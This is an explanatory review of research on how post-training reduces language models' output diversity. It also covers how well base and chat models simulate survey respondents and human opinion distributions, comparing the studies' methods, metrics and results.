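Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found that the amount of diversity lost at each stage of post-training depends heavily on the data. They took 13 versions of Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters and generated 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, stories and questions about values. Their main measure turns each output into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averages the distance between every pair. The "thinking" version lost 62% of the base model's diversity in supervised fine-tuning, where it learned from the outputs of only two other models. DPO then removed 4 percentage points and reinforcement learning restored 4. The ordinary chat version, which learned from a broader mix of sources, lost 38% in supervised fine-tuning, another 23 points in DPO and 5 in reinforcement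 learning. The two versions kept similar shares of the original diversity, 38% for the thinking version and 34% for the chat version.

Six further versions were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, and they kept 93% of its diversity on average. This training had no penalty for moving away from the starting model, so at the optimum a model would give only the highest-reward answers. Training presumably stopped well short of that point. The rewards also came mostly from checkable tasks such as mathematics and code, which put little pressure on the model to change how it writes stories. These versions were much weaker assistants, solving 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 80% for the chat version.

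Rewards based on human preferences can be more damaging. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured two kinds of diversity. For per-input diversity, they drew 16 outputs for each of 500 inputs, scored the variety within each set and averaged the scores. For across-input diversity, they took one output for each input and scored the variety of the whole collection. RLHF greatly reduced per-input diversity and had a smaller effect on across-input diversity. Per-input diversity matters more for a stand-in rater, because many people judge the same item. But Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning, not with the base model, so their result covers only the later part of post-training.

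Some of the lost variety was mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues repeated their measurement on correct outputs alone for tasks with checkable answers. On a test of following formatting instructions, 83% of the drop in diversity remained. On a set of programming problems, less than 10% did, so nearly all of the lost variety there came from wrong programs. Fewer wrong answers help an assistant's users, but a stand-in for people taking a test should also make the mistakes people make. Errors can't explain the loss on questions without a correct answer. On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, the thinking version lost 78% of the base model's diversity. Its answers were closer together in meaning, but the measure does not identify which opinions disappeared.

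### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

Chat models can often state a distribution accurately even when they cannot sample from it. Jang and colleagues tried eight ways of getting GPT-4o to draw one answer per call from the five targets, including telling it about its past bias, showing it 20 examples in the right proportions, and having it reason step by step. The mean TVD was at least 0.43 with every method. It fell to about 0.03 when they asked GPT-4o for the percentages or for a list of 20 answers in a single response.

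One of the failed prompts told the model to pick a random number u between 0 and 1 and then choose the answer whose range contained u. For the 70/30 target, any u below 0.7 meant A. GPT-4o applied this rule correctly in all 200 calls, but its values of u ran only from 0.23 to 0.65, so it always answered A.

The lists of 20 were not really random draws either. The model put the answers in nearly the same order in each of ten separate calls, for example by alternating heads and tails. It seems to construct each list to have the right totals, which requires a list long enough to reflect the proportions. With lists of one answer, the error was as high as in ordinary sampling.

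This comparison makes describing a distribution look easier than it would be in practice. The prompt contains the target percentages, so a model can simply repeat them, but a model standing in for human raters isn't given the human distribution in advance. A more useful test is whether a model can describe a distribution it has to infer.

Jang and colleagues compared two ways of using GPT-4o to estimate poll results, using 100 questions from OpinionQA, a collection of Pew Research Center polls. Each question had five ordered answers. In the usual method, the model answered every question as 100 different personas, each defined by race, sex, age, education, income and party. The combined answers had a mean total variation distance (TVD) of 0.46 from the real poll. When the model was instead asked once for the population's percentages, without personas, the TVD was 0.22. Giving the personas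 the traits of people who had actually answered each question did not help (0.48), so poorly matched personas did not explain the larger error. On the 25 questions where asking for percentages worked worst, it still had a lower TVD than using personas (0.34 against 0.49).

The survey test shows that asking a chat model to play one respondent at a time is a poor way to use it. The test didn't include a base model, so it doesn't show that one would do better.

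Some uses still need a separate answer from each simulated person. For these, Jang and colleagues propose randomly changing the order of the answers, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona from one call to the next. This reduced the error by 21%, from 0.46 to 0.36, without extra calls. On a subset of 13 questions, changing the order and the phrasing accounted for nearly all of the gain. Changes to spacing, punctuation and the opening words achieved only 13% of that gain, and the best temperature setting achieved about 15%.

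Almost any added variation would lower the error of a model that keeps repeating itself, so a lower error does not prove that the new answers are realistic. The differences between parties are a better check. For each question, Jang and colleagues compared the gap between Democratic and Republican personas with the gap in the real poll. When they varied the prompts, the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.68, and the share of questions on which the gap had the right direction rose from 64% to 76%. Pure noise would have blurred these differences. But the variation still comes from the model's sensitivity to wording, which is not the main reason people disagree.

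### Variety within one person and between people

Two populations can give identical poll results for different reasons. Suppose 60% of answers to a question are "yes". In one population, everyone is unsure and says yes with 60% probability each time. In the other, 60% of people always say yes and 40% always say no. A researcher who asks each person once cannot tell these populations apart. If the researcher asks everyone twice, people in the first population repeat their answer 52% of the time, while those in the second always do.

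Jang and colleagues also tested 100 combinations of persona and question, asking GPT-4o each one 50 times. For 57 combinations, it gave the same answer every time. One person with a settled opinion might do that too, but a six-trait persona fits many people who disagree with one another. The missing variety is mostly between people, so making a persona's answers less consistent would be the wrong way to restore it.

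Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, measured the two kinds of variety separately. They relied on an earlier experiment in which people chose the colour they most associated with each of 199 words, and later chose again. Let ΔE be the perceived difference between two colours. The internal ΔE compares one person's two choices for a word, and the population ΔE compares the choices of different people. The score for a word is the average over people of

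|ΔE_internal − ΔE_population| / √2.

The measure is low when two choices by one person differ about as much as choices by two people, which suggests that everyone shares the same loose associations. It is high when each person is consistent but people differ from one another. The human average was 15.82.

Murthy and colleagues tested models by raising the temperature or giving each of 150 simulated people a persona, but no model came near the human average for variety with either method. Models with preference training usually scored the same as or lower than their counterparts without it. Putting unrelated or scrambled text before the question increased variety more than personas did, which suggests that the personas added few real individual differences.

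A second task asked questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Murthy and colleagues used a clustering model to estimate the probability that a population holds more than one concept of each word. For people, the probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians, about whom they disagree more. For most models, it was well below both figures and was not higher for politicians than for animals.

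These results do not directly compare base and chat models. Nearly all the "non-aligned" models had already learned to follow instructions, and one had been through a form of reinforcement learning. Murthy and colleagues left out the only true base model, Llama-2-7B, because it gave so many invalid answers. The experiment therefore mainly measures the effect of preference training. It is still unknown whether base models produce consistent individuals who differ from one another. They might have a good chance of doing so, since a base model can continue a different author's text in each new document. A test would need a prompt that base models can answer reliably and at least two answers from each simulated person.

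### Randomness, creativity and human answers

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four post-trained versions, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. Each model generated 1,500 random integers between 0 and 10. The base models came much closer to an even spread, while the post-trained versions strongly favoured 7. The version with supervised fine-tuning alone was the least uneven of the four, which fits the step-by-step increase in OLMo-2.

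The models also played rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek against a program that could read the probability of each move, so a predictable player would lose. The 70-billion-parameter base model won 75.5% of its hide-and-seek rounds, while the developer's own chat version won 31%. Perfectly random play would win about 86%.

A random number generator would do best at these tasks, and people are poor at choosing randomly. West and Potts point out that people also favour 7 when asked for a random number. When the models wrote ten random integers in a row, the chat versions usually avoided repeats, as people tend to, while the base models repeated numbers about as often as expected by chance. In rock-paper-scissors, the chat versions became more predictable after a win or a tie, as people often do. A stand-in for a person should show these habits as strongly as people do. The base models' better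 scores therefore show that post-training reduces randomness, but don't show that base models answer more like people. The 70/30 target has the same limitation, because its percentages come from the prompt rather than from a group of raters.

Creative tasks are closer to what people do, but researchers usually test whether the outputs are varied or original. West and Potts held poetry contests on four topics, each with five poems from the 70-billion-parameter base model and five from each of two of its chat versions. Human judges picked a base-model poem as the most original in all four contests and never as the most pleasant. The base model also won one contest for overall preference, though its poems typically ranked near the bottom on that measure. Pleasantness was more closely linked to preference than originality was, which may help explain what preference training rewards. The contests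 included only 60 poems, so these results are suggestive at best.

Different chat models may also resemble one another, in which case mixing several of them would not restore the missing variety. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real users and collected 50 responses to each. They measured the similarity of the responses' embeddings, with 1 meaning the same direction. In 79% of cases, responses from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Jiang and colleagues do not establish the cause, but they suggest shared training data or text from other chatbots. If the cause is the pretraining data, switching to base models would not remove it.

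In the same study, Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgements of model responses, with 25 people judging each example, and compared them with models' ratings. Chat models, reward models and models acting as judges matched the human ratings less well when people disagreed about which of several similarly good responses they preferred. A stand-in may therefore be least reliable on the items where the spread of human opinion matters most.

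Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that the similarity scores exaggerate how alike the models are, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and often a format. From the original responses, they picked pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Depending on how they sorted the ideas, 20% or 32% of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of same-request pairs scored above 0.8 under a sampling method meant to increase variety. Some excess similarity remains, but much of the raw score comes from answering the same request.

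Schaeffer and colleagues also question what the similarity means. About 90% of the original responses to a request for a metaphor involving time compared it to a river. This may reflect a collapse in variety, or the models might be faithfully copying human writers, who have described time as a river since antiquity. Telling these explanations apart requires human answers to the same request. The researchers collected a small set from online workers, but did not use it as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

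## Opinion surveys answered one simulated respondent at a time

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, the poll collection that Jang and colleagues later used. It has 1,498 questions from 15 polls, with answers broken down by 60 American demographic groups. Santurkar and colleagues put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and read each model's answers from the probabilities it gave the option letters. They scored how closely these matched people's answers using Wasserstein distance, rescaled so that 1 is a perfect match.

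The base models' answers were closest to those of people with low incomes, moderate politics and a Protestant or Catholic background. The answers from OpenAI's feedback-trained models were closest to those of liberal, well-educated and wealthy people. But these models didn't represent wealthy people better than the base models did. The base model davinci scored 0.801 for people earning under $30,000 a year and 0.777 for those earning over $100,000. The feedback-trained text-davinci-003 scored 0.692 and 0.708, so it was further from both groups, though closer to the higher earners than to the lower earners.

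The main reason was that text-davinci-003 gave more than 99% of its probability to a single option on most questions. Its approval rating for Joe Biden, for example, was above 99%. It tended to give the most common view among liberals and moderates and leave out dissenting views within those groups. Asking the models to answer as members of a particular group helped a little, but by about the same amount for every group, so the gaps between well and poorly represented groups remained.

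These models are long obsolete and were not closely matched pairs. AI21's feedback-trained model, for example, behaved much like the base models. Still, Grief-Albert and colleagues note that several later survey studies chose base models because chat models' opinions seemed skewed.

### Answer order and the even split

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, argue that scores like these reflect the human groups more than the models. They gave 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, on topics such as sex, health insurance and work, and compared the models' answers with those of about 3.2 million people.

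Every model tended to favour the option labelled "A", regardless of its content, and small models did so most strongly. When the researchers relabelled option B as "I", which starts even more English sentences, small models favoured "I" instead. To correct for this, the researchers asked each question with the options in many orders and averaged the results by content. Suppose a model always gives 80% to option A. It then seems to describe a population that is 80% male when "male" is listed first, and 80% female when "female" is. Averaging the two gives 50/50, which shows that the model was responding only to the letter.

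After the correction, the base models' answers were almost perfectly even on every question, regardless of model size. People's answers are nearly even on sex but very uneven on whether someone has given birth in the past year, and the base models did not reproduce this difference. Chat models' answers were less even, but not consistently closer to the census. Post-training clearly brought answers closer to the census only in the largest models. Even GPT-4, whose answers were the closest, was nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

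A model that spreads its answers evenly across the options will seem to represent whichever group is most evenly divided. In the OpinionQA polls, low-income people, moderates, Protestants and Catholics are the groups closest to an even split within their demographic categories. People over 65 and widowed people, whom Santurkar and colleagues found poorly represented, are the furthest from one. The base models' apparent resemblance to certain groups may therefore not be evidence of whose writing they were trained on.

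A base model could look human on divided questions just because it has no preference between the answer letters. An even guess between two answers has a total variation distance (TVD) of 0 from the human responses if people split 50/50 and 0.4 if they split 90/10. Hu and colleagues found that base models were more accurate where people disagree and chat models were more accurate where they agree, which is the pattern this effect would produce.

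The objection is stronger against the multiple-choice method than against base models themselves. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the test with opinion polls and with other prompts, including an interview format, but all of these tests used lettered options. The researchers suggest that smaller models may be unable to use such options. A model with this problem could still write realistic answers in its own words.

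### Free-text answers from matched pairs

Grief-Albert and colleagues avoided the problem by collecting free-text answers to 59 questions about economic issues from a 2019 Pew poll, which had originally offered four ordered options for each. Three matched pairs answered them under seven conditions: with no description of the respondent, and as a Democrat, a Republican, a very liberal person, a very conservative person, a Protestant and someone with a high income. A model sorted the answers into Pew's categories, and agreement between its labels and those of a research team member was κ = 0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

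The table gives the average error over the seven conditions, with TVD first and Wasserstein distance second. Lower is better. An even guess scores 0.271 / 0.582.

| | Base, one person at a time | Chat, one person at a time | Base, stated percentages | Chat, stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 / 0.457 | 0.458 / 0.703 | 0.236 / 0.492 | 0.213 / 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 / 0.415 | 0.372 / 0.573 | 0.278 / 0.605 | 0.285 / 0.603 |
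| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 / 0.443 | 0.427 / 0.643 | 0.223 / 0.460 | 0.185 / 0.347 |

When the models answered as one person at a time, each base model beat its chat version in every condition and on both measures. By TVD, however, the base models beat an even guess in only 11 of 21 comparisons. They beat it in all six comparisons for Democrats and very liberal people, but lost to it in all six for Republicans and very conservative people.

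This pattern is evidence that the base models were not just splitting their answers evenly. Democrats and very liberal people favor particular answers more heavily on these questions, so the even guess is less accurate for them. Its TVD rises from 0.251 for the general public to 0.325 for Democrats and 0.343 for very liberal people. A model that split its answers evenly for everyone would show the same increase, but the base models' errors rose much less, from between 0.24 and 0.25 for the public to at most 0.28 for either group. Republicans' answers were closer to an even split, and the base models departed from it in ways that made their predictions worse.

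The Wasserstein results are stronger: the base models beat the even guess in 20 of 21 comparisons. The exception was Qwen simulating a very conservative person, which lost by 0.005. Unlike TVD, Wasserstein distance takes into account how far apart the answers are. Suppose people split 50/30/15/5 on a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". A model that answers 20/60/15/5 has a TVD of 0.30, the same as an even guess. But the model only moves 30% of people from "strongly agree" to the next answer, so its Wasserstein distance is 0.30. The even guess moves many people from agreeing to disagreeing, so its distance is 0.75.

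Dividing the Wasserstein distance by the TVD gives how many steps off the misplaced answers are on average. The average is about 1.6 to 1.7 steps for the base models and 2.1 for the even guess, so the base models more often get the general direction of opinion right. The chat models' misplaced answers are only about 1.5 steps off, but there are many more of them.

Random sampling also makes the base models look slightly worse than they are. About 80 of each base model's 100 answers were usable. If people split evenly over four answers, a perfect simulator would still have a TVD of about 0.08 with 80 draws. An even guess has no sampling error because it involves no random draws.

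The order mostly reverses when the models state percentages for the whole group. The two larger chat models beat their base versions on both measures, while the 7B pair is nearly tied, with the base model slightly lower on TVD. The larger chat models' stated percentages also beat all three base models' simulated respondents on TVD, and the Olmo 32B chat model's percentages beat them on Wasserstein distance too. Someone who needs only the totals therefore has little reason to simulate individuals with models like these.

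Grief-Albert and colleagues also tried reading the probabilities of the answer letters from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The base model beat the chat model at every size, but the 14B base model was close to an even guess. This result fits the objection about multiple choice and is one reason the researchers used free text for their main results.

### Differences within and between groups

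A simulated population can be wrong in two ways that a single average error does not reveal. Members of the same group can be too similar to one another, which is called homogenisation. The differences between groups can also be too small, which blurs the groups together, or too large, which is stereotyping.

The chat models in this study varied too little within groups and exaggerated the differences between groups. Even at a raised temperature, their answers to the same question shared two-word phrases 8 to 14 times as much as the base models' answers did, and the differences between their groups were about twice as large as the real ones. The base models varied more within groups, but their differences between groups were only 66% to 70% as large as the human ones. For example, if 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support a policy, shrinking the gap to 70% of its size might give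 57% and 43%, while doubling it might give 70% and 30%.

Low variety within groups can exaggerate the gaps between them. If a model gives every simulated person their group's majority answer, the 60/40 example becomes 100% and 0%. Low variety alone could therefore explain the chat models' doubled gaps, although the assistant could also be giving a caricature of each party that overstates their differences.

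Grief-Albert and colleagues ranked all 15 pairs of groups by how far apart their answers were, to check whether the models reproduced which groups are most alike. The base models' rankings correlated with the human ranking at 0.61 to 0.75, compared with 0.35 to 0.59 for the chat models. The 70% figure for the size of the gaps is less certain. Two sets of 80 random answers from the same evenly divided population would differ by a TVD of about 0.11 by chance, which makes the base models' groups look further apart than they are, so the true shrinkage may be greater.

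In other tests, base models barely responded to group labels. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, asked models how people in 65 countries would answer the World Values Survey. They scored the models by one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, so 1 is a perfect match. Llama 3 8B scored 0.765 as a base model and 0.613 as a chat model. But when the researchers replaced the country in the prompt with a random one, the base model still scored 0.764. Its predictions evidently reflected how people in general answer, or at least avoided extreme answers, without using the country's name.

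Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, found the same insensitivity in the base model Llama 2 7B. In real polls, the more people differ in education, the more their answers differ. The model's predictions did not follow this pattern when the education level in the prompt changed.

The base models that Grief-Albert and colleagues tested did respond to labels. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because one of them also has 7 billion parameters. These models were newer and wrote free text, and most of their labels were political, which may predict someone's economic views better than education does. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time.

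### Training on survey data

If base models can predict roughly how people answer but use group labels poorly, training them on real polls might correct that. Cao and colleagues and Suh and colleagues both trained models to match the probabilities of the answer letters to each group's published distribution. Both minimised KL(H ‖ M), the same direction as in pretraining.

Suh and colleagues trained models on the answers of 22 American groups to 3,229 Pew questions. They tested the models on OpinionQA and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance for one matched pair, on a smaller scale than in the previous table. The last row compares human samples with each other, which gives a realistic lower limit for the distance.

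| | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B base | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 0.308 | 0.383 |
| Base, after survey training | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Chat, after survey training | 0.109 | 0.148 |
| Even guess | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Human samples | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Before survey training, the base model was barely better than an even guess, consistent with the near-uniform objection. The chat model was much worse because it put most of its probability on one letter, such as "A". Larger base models did better, and Llama 3 70B scored 0.138 on OpinionQA (lower is better) without survey training. It did best when the group label appeared as the answer to an earlier survey question. When the prompt instead told it to answer as if it belonged to the group, it scored 0.209, which is worse than guessing.

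Survey training nearly removed the gap between the base and chat versions on OpinionQA, but the base model kept a clear lead on the General Social Survey. Training also taught the base model to use group labels, even for age groups and education levels absent from the training data. When Suh and colleagues trained the base model on only the most common answer to each question, its OpinionQA score improved only to 0.163 (lower is better), compared with 0.106 when they trained it on the full distribution of answers.

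Cao and colleagues instead found a small reversal, with the chat version of Llama 3 8B scoring 0.823 after training and the base version 0.812. The chat model still scored 0.786 when the prompt named the wrong country, so most of its improvement came from learning how people typically answer. On questions outside the training data, the base model improved by only 0.01 to 0.02, and the chat model finished at most 0.01 ahead.

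The two studies used different surveys and models, and each compared only one matched pair, so they don't settle whether a base or chat model is the better starting point. They do suggest that the choice matters much less once a model has trained on relevant polls, though this is little help with a new kind of question that no similar poll covers. The trained models also predict answer letters for a whole group, so they don't provide a simulated person who can explain an answer.

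The order of the answer options also remains a problem. When Cao and colleagues shuffled the options, their trained chat model's score fell from 0.88–0.89 to about 0.82 on questions it had seen in training, and by 0.02 to 0.03 on new ones. The model had evidently learned the usual order of the answers to some extent, though Cao and colleagues consider the drop a minor concern because the gains from training are larger.

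Training on surveys does not guarantee varied answers either. Cao and colleagues found that the answers of all their models varied less between countries than people's answers do, both before and after training. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* describes a more extreme case with simulated individuals.

On one question from the World Values Survey, this 2026 paper found that GPT-4o and a survey-trained version of the chat model Tulu 3 gave every simulated respondent the same answer. Both were right 79% of the time, more often than the models that varied their answers. A model can therefore score higher on individual accuracy by never predicting the less common answers.

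### Life stories in place of labels

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and prompts it with a life story instead of a short label. In *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* (2024), Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues had base models write about 10,000 of these stories in response to prompts like "Tell me about yourself."

The stories rarely mention every trait that a pollster needs. Moon and colleagues therefore put demographic questions to each simulated person several times and estimated the probability of each trait. To represent a real respondent, they chose the story with the highest value of

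w = P(trait 1 matches) × P(trait 2 matches) × … × P(trait k matches).

The method added the real respondent's traits to the chosen story and presented the survey questions in order, keeping earlier answers in the prompt. One version could reuse a story for several respondents, while another used each story only once.

The tests used three Pew polls, with six to eight questions from each. The poll about medicine and food was also run on the chat versions of the two main models. With the reusable stories, Llama 3 70B had an average Wasserstein distance from the human answers of 0.227 as a base model and 0.413 as a chat model. For Mixtral 8x22B, the figures were 0.247 and 0.472. Two random halves of the human sample differed by only 0.057, so even the base models were far from matching a real sample.

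The choice of base or chat model mattered much more than the stories did. On the same poll, the Llama base model had an error of 0.238 with a plain list of traits in question-and-answer form, only slightly worse than with a story. For Mixtral, a short biography listing the traits beat the reusable stories on the other two polls, with errors of 0.359 versus 0.392 and 0.237 versus 0.320. When Moon and colleagues assigned stories to respondents at random, the Llama base model's error rose to 0.270, higher than with either kind of trait list.

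Model size also mattered. With reusable stories, the base model Llama 3 8B scored 0.416, about the same as the 70B chat model, so a small base model is not necessarily a better simulator than a much larger chat model.

Stories might help more when one simulated person answers several questions, because a person's answers are related. Someone who distrusts one food technology, for example, may distrust another. Moon and colleagues measured how far the correlations between a model's answers were from those between people's answers, so lower scores are better. On the medicine and food poll, the Llama base model scored 1.07 with stories and 1.18 with the question-and-answer list. Its chat version scored 1.85 with stories. The two halves of the human sample differed from each other by 0.42.

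Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that simulating whole respondents is hard without such help. They had models fill in the entire census questionnaire, with each model's earlier answers included in its input. A simple classifier could tell these questionnaires from real ones more than 90% of the time for every model, base or chat. A model can match the totals on each question and still produce combinations of answers that real people seldom give.

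The later paper *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) makes the stories longer by replacing the single opening question with an interview of several turns, and uses a language model to check the results for consistency. *Anamnesis* (2026) turns the approach into an open-source platform that generates stories with base models, balances them by demographic group and runs a researcher's own questions.

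Some of the variety in base models' answers may be noise, which can bring their totals closer to those of a divided public without making any simulated respondent more realistic. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) compared how people and models judged short descriptions of people or situations in experiments that varied the details. Across 200 answers to each description, the chat models varied less than people did. The base models gave many more invalid answers, and their valid answers were unstable enough that the researchers warn against reading much into the effects they found.

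## Asking a model to state the whole distribution

A chat model asked for the whole distribution forecasts how respondents will answer rather than answering as one of them, so its tendency to repeat one answer matters much less. Meister and colleagues found that models describe the distribution of opinions better than they reproduce it by sampling, as was also the case with biased coins. Later studies tested how to word the request, how accurate the stated percentages are, and how many human interviews these estimates could save.

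### Percentages, averages and spreads

Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, compared several ways of asking. They used 727 Americans' ratings of how moral 144 short scenarios were, on a nine-point scale, and answers to 36 questions about family values from an international survey in 32 countries.

In one method, the researchers asked a model for the share of people who would choose each answer. In the other, they asked only for the average answer and the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around the average. They turned these two numbers into a distribution by drawing 1,000 answers from a bell curve cut off at the ends of the scale. They also averaged the distributions from the two methods. The table shows each distribution's total variation distance (TVD) from the human answers, so lower is better. The survey columns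 use the combined answers from all 32 countries.

| | Scenarios: GPT-5 | Scenarios: GPT-3.5 | Scenarios: Qwen3 32B | Survey: GPT-4.1 | Survey: Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| One persona per respondent | – | – | – | – | 0.37 |
| Stated percentages | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Average and standard deviation | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
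| Both methods averaged | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

Every direct request beat repeated sampling. Stated percentages worked well for GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, while GPT-3.5 and Qwen did better when asked only for the two numbers that define a bell curve. Qwen gave usable percentages for only 81 of the 144 scenarios. A bell curve has a single peak, so it cannot describe a public split into opposing camps. However, a longer prompt that also asked about the curve's shape and a possible second peak did worse than the two-number version for every model.

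The scenario results exaggerate the advantage of asking for the whole distribution over sampling, because the repeated-sampling prompt asked for the model's own moral rating while the other prompts asked about human participants. But the gap was just as large in the survey comparison, which is fairer because its sampling prompt told the model to answer as a randomly selected participant.

The models could also partly predict where people disagree. GPT-5's estimates of the standard deviation of human ratings correlated with the actual values at 0.53. The models' confidence in their own moral ratings was less informative. Higher confidence went with smaller errors for GPT-3.5 and larger errors for GPT-4o-mini, and had no clear relation to error for GPT-5. Researchers therefore can't rely on a model's confidence to identify its mistakes.

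### SimBench

Hu and colleagues tested stated percentages on a much wider range of behaviour. SimBench's 20 datasets include opinion polls, personality questionnaires, moral dilemmas, gambles, joke ratings and safety labels for chatbot conversations, with participants from more than 130 countries. The score for each question is

100 × (1 − model's TVD / even guess's average TVD on the dataset).

The best of the 45 models was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a chat model, which scored 40.8 out of 100. The best base model, OLMo 2 32B, scored 15.9. Ten models scored below zero, worse than an even guess.

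These two models differ in much more than post-training. The full results also contain 13 matched pairs, which give a closer comparison.

| | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.8 | −12.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.7 | −1.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.8 | 6.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.6 | −21.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.1 | −0.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7.7 | 18.6 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 13.8 | 9.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.9 | 20.8 |
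| Gemma 3 27B | 5.5 | 18.3 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 15.9 | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 12.3 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.2 | 16.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.3 | 27.6 |

The base model won all five pairs with fewer than 10 billion parameters, while the chat model won seven of the eight larger pairs. A small chat model is therefore a poor choice even for estimation, and several did much worse than an even guess.

Models were most accurate on ordinary survey questions and less accurate on choices such as gambles and moral dilemmas. On questionnaires about manipulativeness and conspiracy beliefs, and on joke ratings, even the best models often did worse than guessing that answers were spread evenly across the options. Hu and colleagues suggest that alignment training may discourage models from representing unusual or socially unacceptable views.

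Extra reasoning did not help much. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.8 to 39.5 when it could reason before answering, and o4-mini's rose by only about one point with more effort. Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Averages* that explicit reasoning made sampled answers less like people's. The models are unlikely to have seen the human data, which came from an unpublished 2010 experiment on how promotions affect instant noodle purchases. For the number of packets bought, the best model had a Wasserstein distance of 1.47 from the human answers. Using the combined human distribution for every promotion gave a smaller distance, 0.64.

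### Agreement, disagreement and the effect of post-training

The average scores combine gains for the chat models on some questions with losses on others. Hu and colleagues grouped questions by the normalised entropy of the human answers and measured how much the score changed from each base model to its chat version. Where people largely agreed, the chat versions gained up to 40 points. The gain fell almost linearly as disagreement rose (r = −0.942) and reached zero near an entropy of 0.8. Above that, the base models did better.

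For a question with two answers, an entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76/24, so the chat models' advantage extends to questions where a sizeable minority disagrees. The earlier 50/30/20 example has an entropy of 0.94, which is in the range where base models did better.

The correlation is so strong partly because each point in the analysis averages many questions. In a separate regression on individual questions, entropy, dataset and choice of model together explained only 17% of the variation in TVD. The pattern holds on average but is a weak guide to which model will do better on a given question.

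Hu and colleagues then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of post-training's effect comes from making answers less varied. They used one regression to estimate how much lower the entropy of answers was for chat models than for base models, and a second to estimate how the score depended on both entropy and model type. Both regressions controlled for human disagreement, the dataset and the model family.

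The normalised entropy of chat models' answers was 0.11 lower than that of base models', and each additional unit of entropy was associated with 15.6 more points. Multiplying the unrounded figures gives a loss of 1.74 points. With entropy held constant, chat models scored 6.46 points higher, for a net gain of 4.72. Hu and colleagues attribute the 6.46 points to benefits such as better instruction following. The analysis cannot confirm this, because those points reflect every difference between the two types of model apart from the entropy of their answers.

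### Two problems with the trade-off

One such difference is the elicitation method, since only the chat models stated percentages. When Hu and colleagues read token probabilities from chat models too, the scores were much lower for every model tested and often far below zero. The net gain of 4.72 points would therefore probably become a loss if both types of model were scored from token probabilities. The entropy analysis has the same problem, since it compares the spread of a base model's token probabilities with that of a chat model's stated percentages.

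A full comparison would also require asking the base models for percentages. Grief-Albert and colleagues did this with three matched pairs, and the two larger chat models still beat their base versions. Post-training probably helps larger models with estimation, but SimBench does not show by how much.

The other problem is that near-even answers look accurate wherever people disagree, as in the opinion surveys. For example, if people split 90/10 on one question and 60/40 on another, an even guess has a TVD of 0.40 on the first and 0.10 on the second, for an average of 0.25. A chat model that is always 15 percentage points off has a TVD of 0.15 on both, so it is more accurate than the even guess on average but less accurate on the 60/40 question.

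| People's answers | Score of an even guess | Score of the chat model | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 / 10 | −60 | 40 | +100 |
| 60 / 40 | 60 | 40 | −20 |

The chat model is equally accurate on both questions, but the comparison still shows the same pattern as SimBench, with a large gain where people agree and a small loss where they disagree.

Some of SimBench's base models were close to this case. On the questions about whole populations, the Llama 3.1 70B base model had an average TVD of 0.331, hardly better than the 0.335 of an even guess. The best base models had about 0.27, so their predictions clearly reflected something about how people answer. Comparing each base model with an even guess on the divided questions alone could show how much of the trade-off is real.

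The chat models' stated percentages were less accurate where people disagreed. In the regression, their TVD was about 0.10 higher at an even split than at complete agreement. Near-even answers don't explain this part of the pattern.

### How many people a model is worth

SimBench's models date from April 2025 or earlier. Researchers also can't tell from a score of 40 out of 100 how many interviews a model could replace. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* and expressed their accuracy as a number of people.

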